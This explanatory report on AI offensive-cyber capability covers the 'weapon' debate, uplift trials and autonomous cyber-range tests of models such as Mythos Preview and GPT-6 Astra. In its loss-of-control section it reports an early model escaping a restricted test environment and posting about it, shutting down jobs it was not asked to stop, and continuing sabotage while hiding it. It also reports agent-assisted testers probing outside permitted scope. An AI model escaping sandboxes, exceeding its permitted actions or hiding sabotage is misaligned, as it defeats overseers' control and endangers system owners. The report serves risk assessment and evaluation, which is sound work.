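Commentators disagreed about whether Anthropic gained from its 2025 announcement. Constellation Research's *Anthropic* (2025) argued that the company was winning "enterprise credibility" by being open about misuse. heise online's *Threat report* expected the announcement's blunt findings to damage AI's reputation. Both could be right, because corporate buyers may trust a supplier that reports abuse while the general public trusts AI less. The verb "weaponize" does suit a vendor in one way, because it directs attention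 to criminals and away from the product.

The models that the press called weapons were also largely missing from Anthropic's later list of notable misuse. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which people used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and that was illicit distillation, in which someone used the model's output to train another model. Restricted access probably explains part of their absence. Anthropic also chose the cases and could include only misuse it had detected.

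### Dual-use models and the Five Eyes warning

Security companies often prefer to call the models dual-use. A May 2026 New York Times article, republished in The Star as *Is Anthropic's new AI really that scary?* (2026), quotes Anthony Grieco, chief security officer of Cisco, which had access to Mythos Preview. Grieco agreed that the model was better than earlier systems at combining several flaws into one attack, but Cisco used this ability to decide which flaws to fix first.

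Gary McGraw, a veteran security researcher, took the dual-use argument further, saying that the technology was "not too dangerous to release" and that hoarding it left the real problem unsolved. Pavel Gurvich of Tenzai and Stanislav Fort of Aisle also wanted wider access. Both have a commercial interest in it, because they run security companies that could use a powerful model in their work.

Governments require export licences for many dual-use goods because some buyers might misuse them, so calling something dual-use does not settle who should have it.

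On 22 June 2026, the leaders of the Five Eyes cyber agencies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that frontier models would transform "both offensive and defensive cyber capabilities". They added: "The timeline is not years, it is months." They did not use the word "weapon", and they named no model, company or hostile country.

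The agencies' advice was almost entirely about securing the systems that attackers might target. They asked organisations to disconnect systems that do not need to be online, install fixes faster, deal with unsupported software, limit who can reach critical systems and rehearse for incidents. They also urged defenders to use AI. The agencies admitted that these actions "are not new", and according to CyberScoop's *Intel agencies*, the guidance had barely changed in decades.

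Some of the coverage was more dramatic than the statement. The headline of *'Act now'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described AI models "specialized for cyber attacks" as only months away, although the agencies had written about frontier models in general. CyberScoop reported that the agencies expected models capable of "wreaking havoc" to become publicly available within months, but the statement does not discuss public release. Dawn's *Five Eyes spy alliance warns AI can outpace cybersecurity norms* stayed closer to the text, quoting the agencies' line that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated within months.

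Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, linked the agencies' warning to China, which they had not mentioned. He told the press that the warning underscored what his committee had heard from industry, that China was months or even weeks from matching American frontier AI. He used this to argue that federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators needed help to use American models.

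### The "cyber nuclear weapon"

Two days after the Five Eyes statement, Zhou Hongyi, the founder and chief executive of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, spoke at a conference in Beijing. According to Leiphone's *360发布“中国版Mythos”图龙锋*, he said that Mythos could find flaws, analyse them and even build "weapons" for cyberattacks, which made it equivalent to a "cyber nuclear weapon" (网络核武器) for the AI era. Zhou used "weapon" for both the model and what it produces, but Herr and Rosenzweig's definition would distinguish between the two.

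Zhou was talking about Anthropic's product. The News International's *New AI weapon?* (2026) reports that he also applied the phrase to his own company's system, but neither Leiphone nor Shen's *Mutually assured disruption?* (2026) does.

In AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Zhou mostly described AI that finds vulnerabilities as a strategic national asset, useful for protecting critical infrastructure and for gaining an offensive advantage. He called it a "powerful weapon" that "cannot be held only by others". He complained that American organisations could use Mythos to scan Chinese software while Chinese companies could not even see the model. The US government had also just ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of a less powerful version. On this view, states are responsible for the technology, and China should respond by building its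 own.

Shen reports that Zhou wanted a "reciprocal strategic deterrence capability", like that of nuclear-armed states. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* compared his rhetoric to that of the Cold War. The nuclear comparison has a serious weakness, because a country cannot make its cities immune to nuclear weapons by owning some, but it can use a model like Mythos to find and fix its own software flaws, as Zhou urged Chinese companies to do. A software flaw is also hard to use as an open threat, because a rival who learns of it can fix it. Zhou's statement that nobody can find every flaw gives the comparison some support, since a rival might always have another one in reserve.

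Zhou was also selling a rival product. In the same speech he launched Tulongfeng, which he called "China's version of Mythos", and an alliance that would give selected Chinese companies early access to it. Qihoo 360 said the tool had found 3,432 vulnerabilities, of which Chinese authorities had confirmed 105. Reuters could not verify these figures. Zhou conceded that the underlying Chinese models were 20 to 30 per cent behind, but said his company had made up the difference by combining them with expert knowledge and automated tools. Fear of Mythos makes a domestic rival more valuable. Zhou also sits on China's top political advisory body, so he was speaking to the government as well as to customers.

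### Practitioners who find the label inflated

After the contractor Booz Allen published a benchmark called the Cyber Weapon Index, the security practitioner Adrian Sanabria wrote, "Apparently AI models are weapons now" (*There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, September 2026). He found the benchmark's design fairly straightforward but objected to concluding from a high score that a model could hack any company. The published results left out the cost of an attack, and he assumed that nobody had been defending the test network.

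Sanabria also doubted that most criminals needed what the strongest models offered, which is an argument about uplift rather than capability. Most criminals want easy money, and they can still get it by exploiting flaws that are years old. He had seen evidence that attackers used AI to improve fraudulent emails, copy websites and carry out parts of an attack, but no increase in the use of zero-days.

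But Sanabria's objection could stop applying as AI improves. He expected criminals to adopt AI quickly once it could do the whole job, and thought cost might deter them only until open-weight models could reliably complete an attack without human help. Someone who uses "weapon" to predict what these tools will become could agree with nearly everything he says.

Other critics accused Anthropic of exaggerating. According to The Star, independent researchers soon showed that existing AI systems could find the same security holes as Mythos Preview. This weakens the claim that the model was uniquely good at finding flaws, but it does not address exploitation, where Epoch AI found a large jump. Gurvich complained that Anthropic had made "very bold claims that we can't assess", because most outside experts had no access to the model.

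### Whether alarm helps defenders

The best reply to these critics is that strong language can make people repair their systems in time. The Observer's columnist credited Anthropic's caution with prompting Jerome Powell, the chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, to call the heads of large American banks to an emergency meeting. A bank that fixes its software after an exaggerated warning has at worst wasted some effort, which is far less than it could lose if a warning came too late.

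This episode is better evidence that alarm gets officials' attention than that the word "weapon" does. Anthropic got their attention by withholding a product. The Five Eyes agencies also called for immediate action without using the word, and they told organisations what to fix.

Calling Mythos a weapon could make defenders complacent about other models, because restricting access to Mythos would seem to solve the problem. Nolan (2026) warned in the headline of *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* that "the real risks may already be out there". CyberScoop pointed out that attackers could already use older commercial models and open-source ones to exploit weaknesses.

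### Restricted access and concentrated power

Some analysts worry more about the policies that follow from treating a model as too dangerous to share than about exaggeration. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that limited releases and export controls concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies. It also warns that officials could use safety measures to discipline companies that displease them. It notes that the US government tightened its approach to AI soon after a public clash over military use of Claude. The weapon label can therefore give a government political leverage, whether or not anyone adopted it for that purpose.

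A practical argument against restrictions is that they gain only a little time, because one researcher estimates that open models lag the most advanced ones by just six to nine months. The Stimson Center would rather governments spend that time and money on faster patching and sturdier systems. It criticizes the Trump administration for instead proposing to cut $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency.

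The proposed cut is evidence that the government was neglecting defence, but it doesn't show that access controls caused the neglect. A government could restrict access and strengthen defence at the same time, and defenders who patch quickly could make good use of six to nine months. The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos and objects mainly to making such restrictions permanent.

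Fort made a related objection in The Star, calling security by obscurity "one of the oldest bad ideas in the field". Security by obscurity usually means protecting a system by hiding how it works. Keeping a tool from attackers while defenders fix their systems is somewhat different, although it also fails if others can build the same tool.

### Loss of control as a better frame

Calling a model a weapon implies that the danger comes from whoever uses it. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argue in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that policymakers should look beyond misuse and ask what a capable model does when it has a difficult goal, some autonomy and imperfect constraints. They use Mythos Preview to illustrate a framework for monitoring loss of control that their organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology, had published two months earlier.

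They draw mainly on Anthropic's documentation. An early version of the model escaped a restricted test environment and then posted about its success on public websites. In another case, a user asked the model to end one evaluation job and it shut down others too. No outsider directed these actions against a victim, so neither pursuing an attacker nor vetting customers would have prevented them. Anthropic reported that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, and that the final model was greatly improved.

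In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, the model did not begin sabotage on its own during ordinary research tasks. When the testers placed it partway through an act of sabotage, it continued twice as often as its predecessors and often hid what it was doing. The second result matters less for everyday use because someone has to set up the situation first, but an attacker or a careless user might do that.

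Verma and Tkeshelashvili want developers to rely less on pre-release tests, partly because Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. They recommend releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use and periodically renewing permission to operate them. By September, Sanabria was referring to weeks of reports that models had broken out of test environments and hacked companies without their owners' knowledge. Attacks like these have no user to blame under the weapon label, so responsibility falls on whoever built the model or set it running.

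## Trials that compare people with and without AI help

Sanabria doubts that most criminals need the strongest models, which is a claim about uplift. The most direct way to test such a claim is to give AI to some people, withhold it from others and compare the results. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign people to the two groups by chance, so the groups should be alike on average except for the AI. If one group does better by more than luck would explain, the AI is the likely cause.

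*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word "uplift" as a label for such studies because the term doesn't specify a study's design or the direction of the effect (people sometimes do worse with AI).

Most of these trials are small. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run such studies or were running them in mid-2025. The experts discussed 16 studies, with a median of 110 participants, and didn't expect to publish three of them because of security or commercial concerns. They also described problems that medical trials rarely have. A company may update its model during the study, and people in the control group may use AI without meaning to, because much everyday software now includes it.

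### The RAND trial

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the research organisation RAND to find out how much AI helps less skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 157 people who attempted a set of security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of them could use AI chatbots running models such as OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half could not use AI.

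The challenges formed three attack chains, which covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Participants had eight hours. Each chain ran from the start of an attack to its end, so the trial tested more than the ability to write a single exploit.

Most of the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background. Aguirre and colleagues call this limited evidence that novices gain more.

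AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. The researchers call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the AI taught people some basics or motivated them to carry on, but did not improve their work equally at every step. Because every step of an attack must succeed, help with an early step adds little to the overall chance of success if a later step is the bottleneck. It could still increase the number of attempts, since people who would have given up keep going. RAND therefore advises companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

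Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences were not significant either. They also cover only the people who finished, who were not a random subset. If AI helped some slower novices finish, the finishers in the AI group were less able on average than those in the control group, and the figures understate how much time AI saves.

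Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of these needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured models with their safeguards working, and does not show how much the same models would help someone who got past the refusals.

### Why "not significant" is not "no effect"

Researchers usually call a difference between the groups significant if a gap that large or larger would occur less than 5% of the time when the AI had no effect. A small trial can fall short of this standard even when the AI helps, because chance alone can produce large differences between small groups.

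When about half of each group succeeds, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two groups of *n* people is roughly

1.96 × √(0.25/*n* + 0.25/*n*)

With 78 people in each group, this comes to 0.157, or about 16 percentage points. The margin widens when researchers analyze novices separately. The table applies the margin to the 18-point gain for novices on RAND's easiest chain. The group sizes are illustrative, and the ranges are textbook approximations, not RAND's own intervals.

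| People in each group | 95% margin | Range around an 18-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 78 | ±16 points | 2 to 34 |
| 39 | ±22 points | −4 to 40 |
| 20 | ±31 points | −13 to 49 |

The middle row shows the result if novices made up half of the participants. It would not be significant, because the range includes zero, but the range also includes a gain of 40 points, which would be alarming. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release should care at least as much about the top of that range as about whether it includes zero.

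A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect. If AI truly raised success from 45% to 55%, a trial with 78 people per group would find a significant difference only about one time in four. An 80% chance of detecting an 18-point gain requires nearly 120 people per group, and the same chance of detecting a 5-point gain requires more than 1,500. RAND's trial was larger than most of those that Paskov and colleagues discussed, but it was far too small to detect a modest effect.

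The comparison between novices and technical participants is weaker still. The two gains differ by 13 points, but each has its own margin of error, and with 39 people in each of the four groups, the margin on the difference would be about 31 points. The trial therefore gives little reason to be confident about whether novices gain more than experienced people.

Failure on the harder chains is more informative. If all 78 people in a group fail at a task, the true success rate is unlikely to be above about 4%. Not quite all of RAND's participants failed, but the result was close enough to rule out a large gain. In 2025, a chatbot did not enable many people to complete those attacks in a day.

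### The same challenges with Claude Code

That conclusion held for only a few months. RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, and the results appeared in June in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The models solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers gave simple instructions that required no real knowledge of security, and they intervened only when processes stopped responding.

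The first of two changes since the trial was the kind of tool. Claude Code carries out most of the steps that a chatbot leaves to the user, any of which a novice can fail at.

The models were also newer. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes a February 2026 estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that the length of security tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The institute measured length by the time a human expert would need. At that rate, task length would have roughly tripled between August 2025, when the trial's newest models were current, and April 2026, the date RAND gives for the capabilities in its rerun. Because RAND changed the tool and the models together, its results cannot show how much each contributed. Running the newer models as chatbots, or the older ones as agents,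 would help separate the two effects.

The rerun tested capability but was not a second trial, because it had no novices and no control group. The people giving the instructions were researchers who knew the challenges could be solved. A real beginner might fail to install the software, give up after a refusal or not notice that a process had stopped. In one case, a model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had made on the target. That run is a poor measure of what an attack on an untouched system would take, but it does show how an agent might exploit a system whose owner has not fully cleaned up after an earlier break-in.

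Even so, the rerun is strong evidence of uplift on these particular challenges. Nearly everyone in the trial had failed the harder ones after eight hours, so if a modest share of novices could repeat what the researchers did, the gain would far exceed any margin of error in the original study. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out these attacks. This is plausible, but they inferred it from how simple the instructions were and did not observe novices doing it.

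The researchers go further and suggest that unskilled people will very soon be able to exploit many unpatched systems, if they cannot already. The challenges were capture-the-flag exercises, in which nobody defends the target. The researchers acknowledge that such exercises leave out any help AI may be giving defenders. They call for tests with active defenders, who can notice an attack and respond to it.

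### Penetration testers with a coding agent

A later experiment, reported in *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), did compare people with and without a coding agent. The researchers matched 40 people in 20 pairs, mainly by penetration-testing experience, and gave one person in each pair, chosen at random, access to the agent. Each participant then had eight hours to test an identical copy of a network resembling a company's. The internal networks sat behind an outer zone, which was the only part reachable from outside.

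Participants had to decide for themselves what to investigate, then report any weakness they could demonstrate. They had no hidden text to retrieve. Security experts scored each finding by severity, from one point for harmless information to eight for complete control of a machine.

| Measure | With the agent | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
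| Mean number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Tested something outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The person with the agent had the higher score in 18 of the 20 pairs. If AI made no difference, a split at least that lopsided would occur about once in 2,500 experiments. Yu and colleagues could find a significant effect with a quarter as many participants as RAND because the effect was very large, matching removed some of the variation between people, and scores record partial progress that a pass-or-fail result misses. Yu's team had also chosen a model that rarely refused requests during authorised testing, whereas half of RAND's AI users met at least one refusal.

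However, the highest score, 158, went to someone working without AI, while the best score with the agent was 135. The people without AI also made 16 findings that nobody with the agent made, 11 of them in the two most serious categories. Yu and colleagues observed that people using the same agent tended to follow similar attack paths, which may explain why they missed some of the same findings.

The researchers also ran the agent alone, once. It scored 76, more than the average person using it, but never got into the internal network. The researchers conclude that people and AI together can get further than either alone. The comparison between people with and without the agent supports the claim that the combination can get further than people alone. The only evidence that it can get further than the agent alone is that single run, and the agent's failure could easily have been bad luck,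 since seven of the 20 people with the agent also failed to reach the internal network.

People with the agent made 505 attempts to test things outside the permitted scope, compared with 8 by people without it, though four participants accounted for most of the 505. This is a serious fault in a professional, who could break into a system whose owner never agreed to a test. A criminal has no permitted scope, so the same behaviour would harm an attacker only if the extra activity gave the attack away.

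### Contests and self-selection

The largest comparison comes from Hack The Box, a company that sells security training. Its *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* covers a three-day online contest in November 2025 with 36 challenges. It compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 teams that did not use them. On average across the challenges, the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams.

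The contest had far more participants than RAND's trial, but its teams chose whether to enter with AI (self-selection) instead of being randomly assigned. A team that can connect an agent to a contest platform is probably more skilled or more motivated than a casual entrant, and might well have solved more challenges even without AI. A larger contest would give a more precise estimate of the difference between the groups, but that difference would still mix the effect of AI with the effect of who chose to use it.

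Casual entrants appear to account for much of the gap. More than half of the human-only teams that attempted a challenge solved none, compared with about a quarter of the AI teams. Among teams that solved at least one, the AI teams solved 27% of the challenges and the human-only teams 16%, which lowers the ratio from 3.2 to about 1.7. Excluding the teams that solved nothing is not a fair comparison either, because AI may be the reason some teams solved their first challenge.

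Hack The Box also compared stronger and weaker teams. The AI teams' advantage in solve rate shrank towards the top of the ranking, while their advantage in speed grew:

| Teams compared | Solve rate, AI teams relative to human-only teams | How much faster AI teams were |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 43% |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 186% |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 312% |

Experienced teams therefore seem to gain more in speed and less in the number of challenges solved. However, the company calls its groups early-career, mid-career and elite but sorted teams by their results in this contest, not by prior experience, so AI may itself have lifted a team of beginners into the top group. The advantage in solve rate must also shrink near the top, because no team can solve more than 36 challenges. The best human-only team solved all 36, and the best AI team solved 32.

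Hack The Box said in its press release that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower and often got stuck in unproductive loops. The company recommends more training in both security and AI. The data may support that advice, but the company also sells such training.

### Novices with a chatbot and novices with an agent

In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how people get stuck. They gave an AI assistant to 41 participants in a 24-hour university contest and analysed 2,299 chat messages. There was no control group, so the results cannot show how much the assistant helped. They do suggest that it helped less because participants often described the problem badly or left out necessary information. People who knew more about security gave better instructions, while some novices kept asking for new answers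 in the hope that one would work.

Knowing how to use AI partly made up for limited security knowledge. Some participants who knew little about security but had more experience with AI achieved competitive scores, and some complete beginners learned enough from the assistant to solve challenges they could not otherwise have attempted. The trial had only 41 participants, three of them experts, so these patterns are suggestive at best.

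Tang and colleagues also ran AI agents on the same 17 challenges, which were new and so could not have appeared in the models' training data. The best of twelve combinations of model and scaffolding would have come second in the contest, at a cost of $96.32, though a user choosing in advance might have picked a worse one. Still, the result fits RAND's rerun. On a task with a clear goal, an unskilled person passing messages to a chatbot can limit performance more than the chatbot does, and an agent largely removes the need for that person.

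The only close study of a novice using an agent on such challenges covers one person. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) follows a computer science student, one of its two authors, as she learns to use an agent framework over almost a year. After practising on beginners' challenges, she tried five from an Austrian national contest and compared her results with those of people who had tried them the year before. Schachner and Wachter conclude that the framework made it easier for her to start by giving her an overview, structure and guidance. She had never tried penetration testing, but she had about six years of experience running and engineering computer systems, so many people would not call her a novice, and RAND might have counted her as technical. A single case also cannot show how many other people the framework would help, or how she would have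 done without AI.

### Why the studies disagree about who gains

RAND estimates larger gains for novices, Hack The Box reports that the best teams sped up the most, and Tang and colleagues found that knowledgeable users benefited more from their assistant. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. Beginners have more room to improve on an easy task, because experts who could already solve it can only get faster. On a task that is too hard for beginners even with AI, only people with some skill can benefit.

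Whether the advantage from AI grows or shrinks as challenges get harder can depend on whether it is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. In Hack The Box's contest, AI teams solved 42.6% of the "very easy" challenges and human-only teams solved 19.1%. On the "easy" challenges, the next level up, the figures were 20.1% and 5.9%. The AI teams' advantage therefore fell from 23.5 to 14.2 percentage points, but rose from about 2.2 to 3.4 as a ratio. Both measures are valid, but the difference in points is more useful for estimating how many more attacks would succeed, because a large ratio can come from a very low starting rate.

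The type of tool probably matters more than any of this. How much a chatbot helps depends heavily on the user's ability to ask good questions, judge the answers and carry them out. Users need less of that ability with an agent when the goal is clear, so agents should help novices most. In Yu and colleagues' open-ended test, however, participants intervened 1,131 times. Almost half of these interventions told the agent what to do next, and the largest share came after the initial break-in, as participants tried to get further. This suggests that skill still matters when the user has to decide which target is worth pursuing, although the researchers did not compare novices with experts.

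None of these studies randomly assigned novices to work with or without a coding agent, the comparison that would best show whether such tools create new attackers. RAND already has suitable challenges and results from people without AI. An agent can now solve all of its easier chains, which makes them of little use, so a new trial would need harder targets and preferably someone defending them. It would also have to be quick, because when RAND published its first trial in May 2026, the models it had tested were at least nine months old and its researchers had already seen newer ones solve every challenge.

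## Tests of AI agents attacking simulated systems on their own

In RAND's rerun with Claude Code, the person giving the instructions had little left to do. Testers can leave that person out, give an agent a target and an objective, and run it many times. They can get results for a new model in days, while a trial with volunteers takes months. These results describe capability, which is only the first step from a model to actual harm. Each kind of test covers a different part of that capability.

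### What each kind of test measures

Capture-the-flag challenges are the simplest to score, because an agent either retrieves the hidden text or fails. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has used them since 2023. Its 95 challenges cover skills such as cryptography, web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that the model succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time. No model could complete such tasks before April 2025. ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that by early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had averaged 71.4% on them and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap that AISI considered within the margin of error.

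Capture-the-flag challenges are designed to have a way in, and the target is usually small. At one recent contest, described in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026), the winning team used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. The three it failed to solve involved about eight gigabytes of data that the organisers had to hand over physically, a video game on a real console, and deceiving the organisers in person. Criminals often deceive people, so the lack of deception in the usual tests is a serious omission. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) also criticises these challenges for being too simple and including little of the monitoring found on real networks.

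Finding flaws in real software is harder to score because nobody knows in advance how many there are, and a model may report some that don't exist. In June 2026, Epoch AI found no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models.

Tests of exploit development avoid this problem by telling the model what the flaw is. Two of the benchmarks that Epoch AI describes show how much the rules can differ:

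- **ExploitBench** uses 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Models earn partial credit on a 16-step scale of increasing control, and the usual security protections are on.
- **ExploitGym** uses 898 vulnerabilities in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs. A model gets credit only if it can run code of its choice, but the usual protections are off.

*ExploitGym* estimates that only 60–70% of its vulnerabilities allow that much control. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 42% for OpenAI's model, which would be about two-thirds of what is possible. The same model scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 39% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. It may have learned about the older flaws in training, or the new ones may be harder. Either way, the perfect score is weak evidence of how it would handle a newly disclosed flaw.

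A cyber range is the most demanding test, because the agent has to explore a simulated network, decide what to attack and link many steps together until it controls all of it.

| Test | What the agent has to do | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag challenge | Break into a small system and retrieve hidden text | Finding a worthwhile target; long sequences of steps |
| Finding flaws in real software | Identify a genuine vulnerability | Exploiting it, and reaching a victim who has it |
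| Building exploits | Turn a known flaw into a working exploit | Finding the flaw; delivery; sometimes the usual protections |
| Cyber range | Take over a simulated network | Often the first way in; people to deceive; usually defenders |

These tests measure little beyond capability. The testers supply the intent by telling the model to attack, and they often remove safeguards that would limit an outsider's access. Without a comparison group of people using other tools, the tests cannot measure uplift. Nobody loses data or money when an attack succeeds, so the tests also give no estimate of harm.

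### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI's first corporate range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system. AISI said this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the range's office systems.

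*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the version of the model Anthropic gave to Project Glasswing's members did better than the early version AISI had tested, finishing The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, luck could easily produce a rise from three to six on The Last Ones, but the result on Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, also suggests an improvement. GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

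AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The earlier ranges had a weak path for models to find, but *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) explains that Zero Energy had no deliberately planted route. It also had stronger security controls.

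| Model | Complete takeovers of Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, so that model has only eleven results, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). A model with a true success rate below about 78% would succeed in all twelve runs less than one time in twenty, though twelve successes do not prove that a model always succeeds. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before. AISI's chief executive had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer.

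The change from failing every time to succeeding every time probably exaggerates how much the models improved. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tested the model with OpenAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 separate challenges based on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. That is a large improvement, but the older model could already solve about 15% of the challenges.

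Small gains in reliability can produce a sudden jump on a range, because the agent has to get through every step. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, each with the same chance of success, and the agent cannot retry. Then

chance of finishing = (chance of success at each step)³²

If an attack takes 32 steps, an agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time finishes 3% of its runs. At 95% it finishes 19%, and at 99% it finishes 72%. Real agents can retry, and some steps are much harder than others, but a model that never finishes a simulated attack may still be only slightly less reliable at each step than one that usually does. Repeated failures are therefore weak evidence that the danger is years away.

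Three conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real attack on a similar company. The models' cyber safeguards were off, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results therefore do not reflect what the public versions would do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model extra access.

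The setup error matters because AISI wanted to know whether a model could break into a network where nobody had left an opening. Because the error gave the models extra access, the results don't fully show that they could. But real companies make configuration mistakes too, and AISI's builders made this one after five months of work and an outside review. AISI still considered the results consistent with the "Critical" rating OpenAI gave both models, which covers, among other things, carrying out what OpenAI calls "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

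### How Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview

Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was a leap in both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Epoch AI examined the two claims separately in June 2026 and reached different conclusions, partly because it had much better evidence for one than the other.

For exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index to compare models that had different sets of scores, then fitted a trend line to the results since early 2025. Mythos Preview scored as high as the trend predicted for about seven months later (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain, but even the low end of its interval is well above the trend. Anthropic's own tests on real software also pointed to a large improvement.

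Epoch AI also explained why some people had seen no difference between the two models. Some had compared GPT-5.5 with the early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Others had used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. The gap appeared on newer, harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

Many of the index's scores come from the companies that built the models, and its benchmarks count success differently. Some give a model one attempt at each task, while one of OpenAI's counts a task as solved if any of 16 attempts works. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts would get credit for such a task 56% of the time. A high score therefore does not always mean that a model is reliable, though this matters little when comparing models on the same benchmark.

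Epoch AI had no suitable benchmark for finding flaws, so it used public records of vulnerabilities. It looked at 21 notable organisations that had used Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. They recorded 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, although the model had found no new classes of vulnerability.

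These organisations were also looking much harder than before. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the project, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security company Aisle says that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased, but recognising a flaw in a selected piece of code is easier than finding it among millions of lines.

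Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, provides a better comparison. Its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. But curl is only one program, and it had been checked unusually well, so it may have had few problems left to find.

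Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too. Its practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. That probably helps maintainers more than attackers, since an attacker needs only one flaw that works and can discard the rest.

### The Cyber Weapon Index

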